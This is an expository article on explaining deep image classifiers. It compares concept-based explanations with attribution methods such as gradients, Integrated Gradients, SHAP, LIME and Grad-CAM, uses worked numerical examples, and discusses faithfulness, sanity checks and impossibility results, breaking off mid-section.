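# Concept-based explanations of deep classifiers, human reasoning, and the limits of attribution methods

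## What an explanation of a classifier is supposed to do

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label, such as the name of a bird species, from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, often many millions of them, using labelled examples. Someone with access to the network can read every constant and still not know why it labelled a given picture as it did. Explainable AI, or XAI, is a research field that tries to describe such decisions in a form that people can follow. It has produced two large families of methods for images. An attribution method scores each part of the input for its share in the output. A concept-based method describes the decision in units such as colours, textures and body parts.

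### From pixels to a label

The western grebe is a water bird with a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye. It is one of 200 species in Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 labelled photographs used in much of the research on explanation. A classifier receives a photograph of the bird as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, that is 150,528 numbers.

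The network processes an image's pixel values in layers. The first layer multiplies small patches of them by stored constants, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Each later layer does the same to the results of the one before it. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for one input. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) uses a bird classifier whose second-to-last layer produces 8,192 numbers per photograph, none of which has a name.

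From these numbers the last layer computes 200 raw scores, one per species. Such a score is a logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of species k = exp(logit of k) / sum of exp(logit) over all species

Suppose the western grebe has a logit of 5, the Laysan albatross (a seabird that also has a white neck) has 3, and the other 198 species have −2 each. The grebe then gets a probability of about 76 per cent and the albatross about 10 per cent, so the program prints "western grebe".

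In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) split the classifier into two parts, f(x) = g(h(x)), where h maps the image x to the activation of a chosen layer and g maps that activation to the output. Attribution methods usually relate the output f(x) directly to the pixels of x, while most concept-based methods work on the activation h(x).

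### Two explanations of one decision

Someone now wants to know why the program printed "western grebe". One possible answer is a saliency map, a picture of the scores from an attribution method. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a common way to compute these scores, which is to take the derivative of the class's logit with respect to each pixel. The derivative measures how fast the grebe logit would change if that pixel changed slightly. For the grebe, the map might be bright over the head and neck and dark over the water.

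The other answer is a list of weighted concepts. A concept is a unit of description at a higher level than individual pixels, such as a colour, texture, part or object, that can recur across inputs. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, stress that each concept covers many arrangements of pixels. For example, "red eye" applies whether the eye is large or small, and whether it is at the left or right edge of the picture. The list could look like this, with invented figures.

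| Concept | Score in this photograph | Weight for "western grebe" | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| red eye | 0.80 | 2.5 | 2.00 |
| white neck | 0.95 | 2.0 | 1.90 |
| pointed yellow beak | 0.90 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| hooked beak | 0.10 | −2.5 | −0.25 |
| Sum | | | 5.00 |

Real classifiers can use this kind of arithmetic. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built a bird classifier that first predicts 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then computes the species with a single linear layer, which takes a weighted sum of those predictions. A list like this supports "what if" questions. For example, setting the score for "red eye" to zero lowers the grebe's logit from 5 to 3. If the albatross's logit gives no weight to eye colour, the two species are then level, at about 30 per cent each.

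Fel and colleagues describe the two answers as "where" and "what". The map shows where the evidence is, but not whether the bright patch around the eye matters because of its red color, its roundness or the edge between dark and pale feathers. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows a picture of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Kim and colleagues point out that each map also covers only one picture, so a person who wants to know how much eyes matter for classifying grebes in general has to go through the maps one by one.

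The list of concepts, by contrast, includes a yellow beak but doesn't show which pixels produced the score, and yellow reeds behind the bird might have contributed. Recent methods try to provide both the concepts and their locations. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), for example, draws a separate map for each named concept.

Kim and colleagues describe the difficulty in terms of two vector spaces. They represent a network's state in a space spanned by pixels and activations, while people reason in a different space, spanned by concepts that nobody has fully listed. An interpretation is then a function from the first space to the second. They expect this function to be imperfect. It may fail for some inputs, and it will not cover every concept a person has.

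### Explaining afterwards, or building the explanation in

An explanation is post-hoc if somebody applies it to a model after training, without changing how the model decides. Saliency maps are usually post-hoc, as are methods that search a trained network for signs of a concept. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model, as Koh and colleagues did when they forced every prediction through the list of attributes. Post-hoc methods are practical because they work on a classifier that already exists and performs well, so its owner need not retrain it or give up accuracy.

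Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations are too inaccurate to rely on, at least where decisions affect people's health or liberty. An explanation that matched the original model completely would be equal to it, making the original unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user does not know which ones. Even an explanation that matched all the outputs could misdescribe how the model produced them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Because both correlate with race in the data, a second model that uses race could reproduce many of the predictions, but "because of race" would still be a false account of how the first model made them.

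Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, accept that explanations are approximations and lose information, but they hold that any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be verified. The grebe table shows why both sides have a point. If the model computes its logit from the four scores, then the last column is exact and no post-hoc method can improve on it. But the table starts from the scores, and how the network got from 150,528 pixel values to 0.80 for "red eye" is as obscure as anything in an ordinary classifier.

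### Convincing explanations that are false

Jacovi and Goldberg's paper also established the terms for this problem. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as holding regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation faithful.

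Hendricks and colleagues wanted to explain a bird classifier's predictions in sentences that ordinary users would understand. They distinguished introspection, which describes the classifier's mechanism ("This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation"), from justification, which explains why the label fits the picture ("This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes"). They chose justification and trained a text generator on people's descriptions of the birds. The generator receives the picture's features and the predicted species. Training rewards it for wording close to the human descriptions and for sentences from which a second program can guess the species.

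*Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up, shows a problem with this reward. In one photograph of a pigeon guillemot, a seabird, the beak is black, but the earlier system's explanation mentions an "orange beak". A generator rewarded for naming typical attributes of a species can learn to name them when they are absent. A reader without the photograph would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

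Here a glance at the picture exposes the error. The grebe sentence is harder to check because the bird does have red eyes. The explanation is true of the bird but may still be false of the classifier, which could have reached its label from the neck alone. Nothing in the generator's training compares the sentence with the computation behind the label. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also want faithfulness measured by degree, because every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this view and adds that a proper check must be able to refute the explanation as well as support it.

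### The appeal to human reasoning

Supporters often say that concept-based explanations suit people because people think in concepts. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) argues that human reasoning often consists of "concept-based thinking", in which a concept corresponds loosely to a group of similar examples, and that explanations in concepts may therefore serve people better. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) contrasts people, who use concepts as coarse representations of reality, with deep networks, which often rely on features that people find hard to grasp. Koh and colleagues claim more specifically that the concepts in their bird and knee x-ray datasets are the ones birders and radiologists reason with.

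This argument has some merit, since a birder asked about the photograph will mention the neck, the beak and the eye rather than pixel values. But it infers how people classify from how they talk. Lipton (2016) observes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the processes by which people decide and those by which they explain their decisions may be distinct. The birder may have recognised the grebe at a glance and assembled the reasons afterwards. Even if she did go through the field marks one by one, the network may not have, and its "red eye" score may have nothing to do with red eyes. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) call concepts a more meaningful interface between models and human reasoning, but also warn that an explanation can name a clinically meaningful concept while an artefact in the image drives the prediction.

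### Four questions

The claim therefore needs splitting into parts that evidence can settle separately:

- Does the explanation reflect what the network computes? This is faithfulness.
- Does each concept score track the thing its name refers to? This is concept validity.
- Do people classify the same inputs in the same way, by the same concepts?
- Do people who see the explanation learn something true from it, or do some task better?

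Plausibility is missing from the list on purpose. It is what a reader perceives before anyone has tested any of the four.

The first two, faithfulness and concept validity, are the easiest to confuse, partly because the literature uses "faithfulness" for both. *VLG-CBM* (2024) says that mismatches between predicted concepts and the image raise doubts about "faithfulness", and *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also uses the word for concept scores, but the issue in both cases is concept validity. Testing faithfulness involves interfering with the network. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), for instance, looks for the smallest set of concepts whose erasure from the activation changes the output. To test validity, researchers compare the concept scores with what the images contain. Elisha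 and colleagues accordingly use two measures. One compares a concept's direction with the activations of image segments that show the concept, and the other compares it with the direction in which the class's logit rises.

An explanation can be faithful without being valid. Suppose the "red eye" score in the table really responds to rippled water, which appears in most grebe photographs. The logit still depends on that score exactly as the table states, but the score has the wrong name. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem: a model may explain that something is an apple because it is red, while its learned "red" lacks the meaning people give the word. Training labels can encourage this. Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy bird annotations by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data are labelled as having black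 wings, every crow is, even one whose wings aren't visible in the photograph.

Conversely, a concept can be valid even when citing it as the reason for a label is unfaithful. A network's activations may contain a good signal for red eyes because it helps identify some other species, while the grebe logit does not depend on that signal.

Usefulness is distinct from both faithfulness and plausibility. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) notes that some methods use all 1,197 concepts labelled in their dataset, and questions whether people can reason with so many. An explanation that long could be entirely correct and still not help anyone. Jacovi and Goldberg construct the opposite case, a fictional system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights, so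 they make better decisions with the system than without it, although by design the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. For this reason, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility as a separate dimension from faithfulness and plausibility.

Likeness to human classification perhaps differs from the other criteria, since it is not always desirable. Suppose a classifier recognises grebes largely by the reeds behind them, and an explanation gives "reeds" a high weight. The score tracks reeds and the logit depends on it, but no birder would identify the species that way. A developer who reads the explanation still learns that the classifier will probably fail on open water, and can collect photographs taken there before anyone relies on the classifier.

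## How attribution methods score the parts of an input

Every attribution method scores the parts of a picture by comparing the network's output for the real picture with its output for altered versions. The methods differ mainly in how they alter the picture. Some change each pixel very slightly, while others fade the whole picture in from black, fill parts of it with values from other pictures, or paint patches grey. The version that represents "nothing there" is called the baseline.

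A function of two inputs shows how much this choice matters:

f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

Suppose a network has a single unit, which adds up its inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero. The inputs, x1 and x2, are the brightness of two pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The output is 1 if both pixels are white and 0 if either is black. The input to explain is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

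### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear classifier, whose logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values. There, a pixel's weight directly shows how much it matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given picture x₀ a linear function approximates its logit S:

S(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀

The vector w is the gradient, which holds one derivative for every pixel value. One backward pass through the network computes all of them. A pixel in a colour picture has three derivatives, and its score is the largest of their absolute values.

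The method needs no baseline. A high score means the logit is sensitive to that pixel. However, because the absolute value drops the sign, the map does not show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the logit.

A common way to turn a pixel's sensitivity into a share of the output is to multiply its derivative by its value. In the example, both derivatives at (1, 1) are 1, so each pixel scores 1 × 1 = 1. The scores sum to 2, although the output is 1.

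The gradient can also understate how much an input matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the input gets a score of zero, even though the output would fall from 1 to 0 if x were 0. They found that in real networks this problem shifts the scores onto irrelevant parts of the picture.

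### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient along the whole way from the baseline x′ to the input x. For pictures they recommend a black image as the baseline, so the path is a gradual fade from black. The score of pixel value i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the output to be explained and α runs from 0 (black) to 1 (the full picture). In practice a program averages the gradient over 20 to 300 steps.

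In the example, the path runs through the points (α, α), where f equals max(0, 2α − 1). The derivative with respect to each pixel is 0 up to α = 0.5 and 1 after that, so it averages 0.5 over the path. Multiplying this average by the change in each pixel, 1 − 0, gives each pixel a score of 0.5. The two scores sum to the output, 1.

Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness, which means that its scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the picture and for the baseline. Each score is then a share of that difference. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines completeness more generally, so that the baseline can also be a whole dataset. In that case, the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the data.

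Designers of these methods often also want linearity, which means that if a network's output is a weighted sum of two functions, its scores must be the same weighted sum of the scores for each function. For example, f + 2·x1 has an output of 3 at (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives 0.5 and 0.5 for f, and 1 and 0 for the function x1. The combined scores are therefore 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.5 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second, which sum to 3. The gradient times the input is also linear, but it is not complete, as the earlier sum of 2 showed.

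The choice of baseline affects the attribution map. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero wherever the image has the baseline's colour, so with a black baseline a pure black pixel always scores zero. For example, a western grebe has a black cap, and any pure black pixels in it would score zero however much the classifier relied on the cap.

### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their scores from cooperative game theory, which has a formula for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. In their method, SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations), the players are the parts of the input and the payout is the model's output. One reveals the parts one at a time, notes how much the output changes as each appears, and averages the changes over all possible orders. With M parts, the score of part i is

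φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of parts that leaves out i, and f(S) is the output when only the parts in S are known.

The two pixels can be added in only two orders. If pixel 1 comes first, the output stays at 0 until pixel 2 is added and then rises to 1, so pixel 2 gets the full score of 1. In the other order, pixel 1 gets it. Each pixel's average score is 0.5, the same as with Integrated Gradients.

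Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also give different scores. For the function min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x1, because x1 is the smaller value all along the path. Shapley values split the output equally, because changing either input alone leaves it at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, acknowledge that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

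SHAP usually replaces the single baseline with data, defining f(S) as the average output over inputs that match the picture on the parts in S. A part's score is then its share of the gap between the prediction for this picture and the average prediction. Suppose each of the two pixels is independently black in half of the data. The average output is then 0.25, so changing only the comparison lowers each pixel's score from 0.5 to 0.375.

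Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores for the parts of the input, only Shapley values have three properties. The scores must add up to the prediction, a missing part must score zero, and a part's score must not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes more. These guarantees apply to the exact values, which are rarely practical to compute. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 parts, and that adding them one at a time in just one of the possible orders takes 10,000 runs of the network. Programs therefore estimate the values by sampling, and often treat the parts as independent of one another, although neighbouring pixels are not. As a result, the network is run on composite images unlike any it saw in training.

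### Local linear fitting

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, does not need access to the inside of the classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. For each of many copies of the picture, they paint a random selection of patches grey, run the classifier and record the probability of the class. A simple linear function g of the patches, each marked 1 for visible or 0 for grey, then has to reproduce these probabilities. The fit minimises

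Σ over copies of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered copy, z′ is its list of ones and zeros, and the weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. To keep the explanation short, g may use only a limited number of patches. A patch's score is its coefficient in g, roughly the amount by which the probability rises when the patch is visible. Grey serves as the baseline.

In one test, Google's Inception network classified an acoustic guitar as an electric guitar, giving "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" 0.24. LIME attributed the error to the fretboard, which looks similar on both kinds of guitar.

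The two-pixel picture has four copies, counting the original. If all four have equal weight, the best fit is g = −0.25 + 0.5·z′1 + 0.5·z′2. The scores are again 0.5 and 0.5, but g gives 0.75 for the full picture, where the true output is 1. If each pixel turned off halves a copy's weight, the scores rise to about 0.67 each. Lundberg and Lee show that the scores are Shapley values under one particular choice of weights, which forces g to match the output exactly for the full and the empty picture. Ribeiro and colleagues' weights are a rule of thumb and don't guarantee Shapley values.

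The result also depends on how the program divides the picture into patches and what it covers them with. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) calls the division crucial, since only patches can receive a score. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) criticizes grey fill because it produces unrealistic pictures, and uses synthetic background instead.

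### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM scores regions by way of a layer inside the network. It is meant for convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last such layer, where they expect the filters to respond to things like object parts. The method takes three steps:

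1. Compute the derivative of the class's logit y with respect to every activation in the layer.
2. Average the derivatives over each feature map Aᵏ, which gives that map one weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where Z is the number of cells.
3. Add up the feature maps with these weights and replace negative totals with zero: L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

Suppose one filter responds to pale plumage and has a weight of 0.5 for "western grebe", and another responds to hooked beaks and has a weight of −1. A cell with activations of 3 and 0 scores 1.5. A cell with activations of 3 and 2 gets −0.5, which the last step changes to zero. The map therefore highlights only the places where the evidence for the class outweighs the evidence against it. Grad-CAM uses no baseline picture, and its scores do not sum to the logit.

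Grad-CAM's map is coarse. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, it had 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covered 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture. But the map depends more clearly on the class. In a picture of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM marked the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer", while maps from some pixel-level methods looked nearly the same for both. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM remain standard teaching material. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), for example, presents them one after the other and describes the raw gradient as noisy.

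### Where, but not what

Even if every attribution score is right, the map may not show which feature the classifier used. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "zebra" and the map is bright over the animal's flank. The classifier may have responded to the stripes, the outline of a horse-like body, or the edge where the flank meets the grass. These features involve much the same pixels, but relying on them leads to different mistakes. A classifier that relies on stripes will probably fail on a zebra caked in mud, one that relies on the body's outline will confuse zebras with horses, and one that relies on the grass edge will struggle with a zebra on sand.

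*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows the same problem with a real classifier and an image of a northern flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted breast. The map was brightest at the head, around the black eye and a red stripe. It did not show whether the colour or the shape of these parts had mattered, or how important they were compared with the feathers. When Achtibat and colleagues split the same decision among the filters of an inner layer, the most relevant feature was a dotted texture, located mainly on the bird's body, which a viewer of the first map would hardly have guessed. Maps for this classifier also highlighted the head or upper body of almost any bird, so the map was not specific to flickers.

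Some methods draw maps for single concepts to help distinguish features that occupy the same part of an image. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) examines an image of an ox that a network misclassified as a dalmatian, and attributes more than half of the dalmatian logit to the concept "spotted". An ordinary map could have highlighted the same hide without separating the spots from the animal's shape.

Attribution methods are limited partly by design. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists implementation invariance among the usual requirements for these methods. Under this requirement, two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same scores, even if they compute those outputs differently. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet this requirement, so their scores can describe what the output depends on but not how the network computes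 it.

Maps of single pictures are also hard to combine. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to summarise a whole model by choosing a few representative explanations. This worked for text because a word such as "posting" is the same feature in every document. A superpixel in one photograph has no counterpart in the next, and they left comparing patches across pictures to later work.

### Relations and absences

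Some facts about a decision cannot be assigned to individual pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so no choice of patches explains the label. Relations between parts raise a similar difficulty, which the two-pixel example shows precisely. The table compares the function in that example with two others, again at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0).

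| Function | Output at (1, 1) | Output if one pixel turns black | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients and Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (x1 + x2) / 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| min(1, x1 + x2) | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The function in the top row needs both pixels, the middle one averages them, and either pixel is enough for the bottom one. The two complete methods give all three functions the same scores, 0.5 and 0.5, so a reader can't tell from the scores whether blacking out a pixel would destroy the output, halve it or leave it unchanged. The gradient, which is not complete, does distinguish the functions, at least here. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that their method does not address interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network", and Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility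 theorems generalize the difficulty.

The position of an image's parts can matter as well as their combination. Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, trained a small network to recognise pictures in which a green square lies to the left of a blue one. A map that highlights both squares would fit equally well if the network responded only to the presence of both colours. The researchers therefore used LIME to pick out the important patches, swapped pairs of them, and recorded whether the network still recognised the pattern. From seven versions of one picture, a rule-learning program correctly recovered the rule that green is to the left of blue. It could do so because the researchers had given it the colours and a list of six spatial relations to choose from, and real photographs do not come with such a list.

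Absences are even harder to show on an attribution map, because a missing thing has no pixels to highlight. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the picture lowers the unit's activation. A negative weight, like the one for "hooked beak" in the grebe table, can produce such a unit. In one of their examples, a network distinguishes Irish setters from other breeds partly by the lack of a spaniel's snout. An attribution map can't show that snout's influence on the classification of a setter, because the snout isn't in the picture.

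Their remedy is to compute the scores for "Irish setter" on pictures of other dogs. If a spaniel's snout gets a negative score, the absence of such a snout probably counts in favour of a setter. Hesse and colleagues caution that attribution scores are noisy and that a negative score does not prove this. The procedure also requires many pictures, but a user who asks about one decision normally gets only one map.

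### What maps were meant to do

Defenders of attribution methods can reply that these critics are asking for something the maps were never meant to provide. Simonyan and colleagues set out to find the "spatial support" of a class in a picture, and *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong, 2017) describes the purpose of such methods as summarising which parts of an image networks use as evidence. Simonyan and colleagues entered their maps in a 2013 contest for locating objects. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, which was trained on marked object positions while their network was trained only on image labels. That is a respectable result for locating objects, but the evidence for a label may lie outside the object.

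Sometimes a user needs to know which part of an image influenced a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier on 20 photographs in which all the wolves and none of the huskies stood in snow. After seeing its predictions, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible cue, and 25 did after also seeing LIME's maps. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. Adding female doctors and male nurses raised accuracy on a balanced test from 82 to 90 per cent.

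Both cases are good evidence for the reply, but they also show why knowing the cue's location was enough. Selvaraju and colleagues did not need to know whether the face or the hair had mattered, because more balanced pictures would correct either bias. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the wolf cue as snow or a light background, so a developer would have to test whether pale sand also produces the label "wolf". Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reports from user tests that maps were sufficient for finding biases in simple settings but of little use in complex ones.

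Another reply is to use the map to answer a narrower question. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes the question "Why P?", which Grad-CAM addresses, from contrastive questions, and describes a variant called Contrast-CAM for the latter. Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients to find regions that count against a class. In the picture with the cat and the dog, this can show which regions would have to be removed to make the network more confident in "cat".

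With a linear attribution method, the map for the grebe's logit minus the albatross's logit is the grebe's map minus the albatross's map. If the white neck supports both classes equally, it cancels out, leaving the evidence that separates them, perhaps a bright spot at the eye. This contrast rules out many explanations that the full map allowed, but it still shows only where the evidence is.

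## Why attribution scores often misdescribe the model

An attribution map might correctly show where the evidence was even if it cannot show which feature the network used. This is hard to check because nobody has a correct map to compare it with. Researchers therefore test maps indirectly, most simply by damaging the network and seeing whether its maps change.

### Scrambling the weights

A map of what a network has learned should change when the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are replaced with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* using Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. They randomised the weights nearest the output, redrew the maps, and continued down through 17 blocks of layers until no trained weights remained. In another version, they randomised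 one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

They also shuffled the labels of two collections of small pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes), and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the false labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures. It has not learned what a zero looks like, so its attribution maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

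The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized, and they still gave positive scores to most of the digit for the network trained on shuffled labels. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

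Integrated Gradients and the gradient times the input gave mixed results. In a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape remained visible after several blocks of the network had become random. The rank correlation between the old and new scores stayed high for absolute values, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A user who looks only at brightness would therefore see much the same bird even when the network can no longer recognise birds.

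Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Some of the maps look strikingly similar to that output. One reason is that methods that multiply by the input always give black pixels a score of zero, so in an image of a white digit on a black background, only the digit can have nonzero scores. A tiny network with a single layer of 3-by-3 filters shows another reason. In this network, a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the units around it are active. The pattern of active units is the same across an even patch of sky, and so is the gradient, but at an edge the pattern changes and the gradient can change with it.

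An edge detector run on the grebe photograph would outline the neck, the beak and the eye, which are also the parts a birder would name. A viewer could easily mistake these outlines for an explanation of the classifier's label.

### Objections to the test

A map can also stay the same even when the attribution method is not at fault. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. Even an untrained network may respond more to the digit than to the empty background, and a trained network should use the digit. The correct maps for the two networks would then look alike, and their similarity would not be evidence against the method.

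To remove this confounder, they designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its maps marked only the espresso for the trained network but both halves for untrained networks.

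Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two tests. In one, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measured how far the probability of the class fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better on this test than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, although it does worse than both on the test that randomizes the model's weights.

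They trace the conflict partly to the way researchers measure whether two maps are alike. The usual measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is small. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore do very well on the test. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so the gradient may owe some of its success to this.

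The other cause is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, neither trained nor random upper layers can, and a faithful map leaves the lake dark in both cases. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its logits still correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should also stay partly the same.

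Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can serve as a yes-or-no check but cannot rank the methods that pass it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, still lists the test as a measure of fidelity, along with refinements such as averaging over noisy copies of the input. The original result now supports only the warning that, for ordinary photographs with one central object, a convincing map from guided backpropagation is poor evidence that the network has learned anything. Passing the test shows only that the scores depend on the weights, so they could still misdescribe how the network behaves.

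### A score with the wrong sign

People commonly read a positive score as a prediction that more of the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues examined whether scores support predictions of this kind. A function of one input shows the difficulty:

f(x) = 0.75x² − x

Suppose the input is x = 1, where the output is −0.25, and the baseline is x = 0, where the output is 0. A complete method must attribute this whole difference to x, the only feature, so x gets a score of −0.25. The slope of f is 1.5x − 1, which is +0.5 at x = 1, so raising x to 1.1 raises the output to about −0.19. A reader could wrongly infer from the negative score that raising x would lower the output further.

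Both numbers are correct. The curve falls from 0 to about −0.33 at x = 2/3 and then rises. The score covers the whole distance from the baseline, but the user wanted to know about the next step.

Such cases are common even among simple functions. Bilodeau and colleagues considered the family axⁿ − x at x = 1, drew a from a standard normal distribution, and used a distribution of baselines for which the average of xⁿ lay between 1/2 and 1. They proved that the score and the slope have opposite signs between a quarter and a half of the time. The rate depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 0 and n = 2, as in the example, the signs differ only if a is between 0.5 and 1, about 15 per cent of draws.

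### The impossibility theorem

The general theorem concerns a user who wants to know how a model behaves when one feature changes by a small amount, and who has narrowed the answer down to two possibilities, g₀ and g₁. For example, the output might rise with the feature under g₀ and fall under g₁, or it might be flat under g₀ and vary under g₁. The user sees only the attribution scores and applies some rule to them, possibly one that involves chance. Two numbers describe how good the rule is:

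- Specificity is the probability that the user correctly settles on g₀, for whichever model with behaviour g₀ the rule handles worst.
- Sensitivity is the probability that the user correctly settles on g₁, for whichever model with behaviour g₁ the rule handles worst.

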